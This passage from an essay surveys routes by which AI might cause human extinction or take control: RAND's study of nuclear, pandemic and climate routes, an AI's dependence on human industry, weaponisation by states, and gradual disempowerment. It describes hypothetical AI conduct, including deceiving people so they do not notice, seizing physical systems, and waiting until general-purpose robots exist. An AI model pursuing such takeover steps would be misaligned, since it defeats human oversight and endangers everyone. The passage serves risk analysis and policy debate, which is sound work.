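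One plan can also affect another. A failed attempt might alert people and make every later attempt harder. A partial success might make later attempts easier, since an AI could spend stolen money on a laboratory. Sotala (2016) notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI which had gradually acquired a lot of power could later find a way to become far more powerful.

### RAND's study of extinction

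RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines three routes in detail. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

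| Route | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People live in too many places, and even all 12,000 or so warheads would leave survivors |
| Engineered pandemic | Could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI took further action against them |
| Deliberate global heating | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would help to cause it | Somebody would have to make vast amounts of powerful greenhouse gases without being stopped |

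The RAND report acknowledges that the heating scenario may disprove the hypothesis, in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. But the scenario would require a few hundred million tonnes of gas, and it is hard to imagine hiding an industry that large.

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the aim of causing human extinction
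- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any one of these four requirements would fail by all three routes. Only the third requirement depends mainly on intelligence. The first is a goal, and the second and fourth depend largely on what equipment exists and who controls it. Still, Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits, but supports safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics.

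In the study, a method succeeds only if it kills everyone, so a nuclear war that killed billions of people would count as a failure. The researchers accept that a capable attacker might combine several methods, in which case no single one would have to kill everyone, and that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, criticised the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The organisation asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND thought of. It also argues that an AI could take control without killing many people, and could then take its time causing extinction. For example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

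The Observatory is right that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. But the Dutch surrendered because a large German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. An AI would need a comparable force, or at least a convincing threat of one, and the example doesn't show how it would get either. One commenter also complained that the reply changes the subject from extinction to control, and asked for a concrete example of a method RAND had missed.

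### An AI that still needs people

AI systems run on chips, which need electricity and cooling. People operate the power stations, make spare parts and replace whatever breaks. If an AI started a pandemic or a nuclear war today, the workers who keep it running would be among the victims. According to RAND's report, the infrastructure that AI depends on would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

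An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason not to destroy human industry early. This counts heavily against scenarios in which a newly escaped AI attacks everyone at once, but it gives much less protection if the AI doesn't care about surviving or misjudges how much damage it could withstand. An AI could also take power and keep people alive to do the work, just as a dictator rules over the farmers and soldiers he needs.

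An AI might not need all of human industry. A few data centres with solar panels and batteries might run for years before too many parts failed. Making new chips would be harder, because it takes highly specialised factories and suppliers in many countries. To become independent of humans, an AI would need robots that could run those factories, mine the materials and repair each other.

Companies may build such robots for their own reasons. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single software update could one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI or its human users. It adds that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people to fix the damage after a large attack. By then people might depend on AI more than it depended on them.

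Vermeer and colleagues suggest designing most robots for particular jobs, requiring good security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A robot that can only stack shelves is of little use in a power station. But they admit that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions would avoid harming economic competitiveness. An AI could also wait, doing useful work until enough general-purpose robots existed, and nobody would see anything wrong in the meantime.

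### People who want to use AI as a weapon

A government or armed group could supply the access that an AI lacks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two paths to catastrophe: people weaponising very powerful AI, or losing control of it. On the first path, the AI doesn't need to escape, because its users give it accounts, money or laboratories. In the third row of the table above, if a government guaranteed the shared step, the total would rise from 49% to almost 99%.

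Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect superintelligence to speed up every kind of military innovation. They think that if only one country had it, that country might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison fits such a country better than an AI acting alone (section 3), because a modern state already has soldiers, factories and allies. But the country would still face rivals with nuclear weapons, which are hard to disable.

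Terrorists usually have the motive for an attack but not the skill or equipment. AI could supply much of the skill, though the laboratory trial in section 4 suggests that 2025 models could not make beginners competent. A group that already had trained members would need less help and could probably do more with it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to keep dangerous AI away from such groups:

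- Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers.
- Companies would protect the files of their most powerful models from theft.
- Companies would check who their customers are and make their models refuse harmful requests.

Governments already use similar controls on uranium and on orders for dangerous DNA. But these measures do little to stop a government from misusing its own AI. For that, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner dominance. A state could sabotage a project only if it found out in time, and the sabotage might start a war.

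Blocking one route can make another easier. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting the best models to governments and trusted organisations could prevent some misuse but also concentrate power. Sharing the models widely would spread power but give more people the chance to misuse them. The four plans in the table do not affect each other in this way, so the arithmetic may make the total risk look easier to reduce than it is.

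### Handing over control step by step

People might also give AI systems power without wanting to hurt anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control through many small decisions, even if AI never improved suddenly and no AI systems conspired to seize power.

According to this argument, economies and governments serve people as well as they do because people can vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also because institutions need their work. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

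Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. Suppose two firms start out the same size, and one lets AI make its decisions while the other has a person check each one. If the first grows by 10% a year and the second by 5%, the first will be about two and a half times as large after 20 years. Most business would then go to the automated firm, even if nobody had decided that AI should run the economy. Patel's prediction about automated firms (section 3) relies on the same kind of competition.

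People might not notice that they are losing power because they could be getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while workers' share of it fell from 60% to 12%, workers would earn twice as much but control a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford basic necessities.

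Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or their influence may organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to opening a door that people then decide whether to go through. But he thinks the conflict over AI could itself be one of the biggest disruptions, and could start before anyone builds a superintelligence.

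Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken. Companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and the resulting policies would make them richer. This is plausible, though companies have lost many political fights when workers and voters had power. Resistance would have the best chance of succeeding early on, when the losses were small and fewer people saw a reason to resist.

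Critics of the argument from intelligence can reply that misuse and gradual handover are different claims from the one they dispute. If an AI becomes powerful because a general or a company director gives it power, that is not evidence that intelligence brings power automatically. If people's decisions are the problem, we can use familiar tools such as arms control, competition law and taxes on AI companies, or require a human to approve important decisions. A rule that applied to both firms in the example would remove the advantage of skipping the checks, at least until a foreign firm without such a rule entered the market.

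Proponents can answer that "automatically" hardly matters if people will give AI the access anyway. They are right that an AI-designed weapon is just as deadly if a government paid for it. But how an AI gets its power affects how long people have to stop it. A company that hands its purchasing to an AI can take it back a month later if it still employs someone who knows how to do the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people for work that AI will soon do, so after ten years there may be nobody left who can do it.
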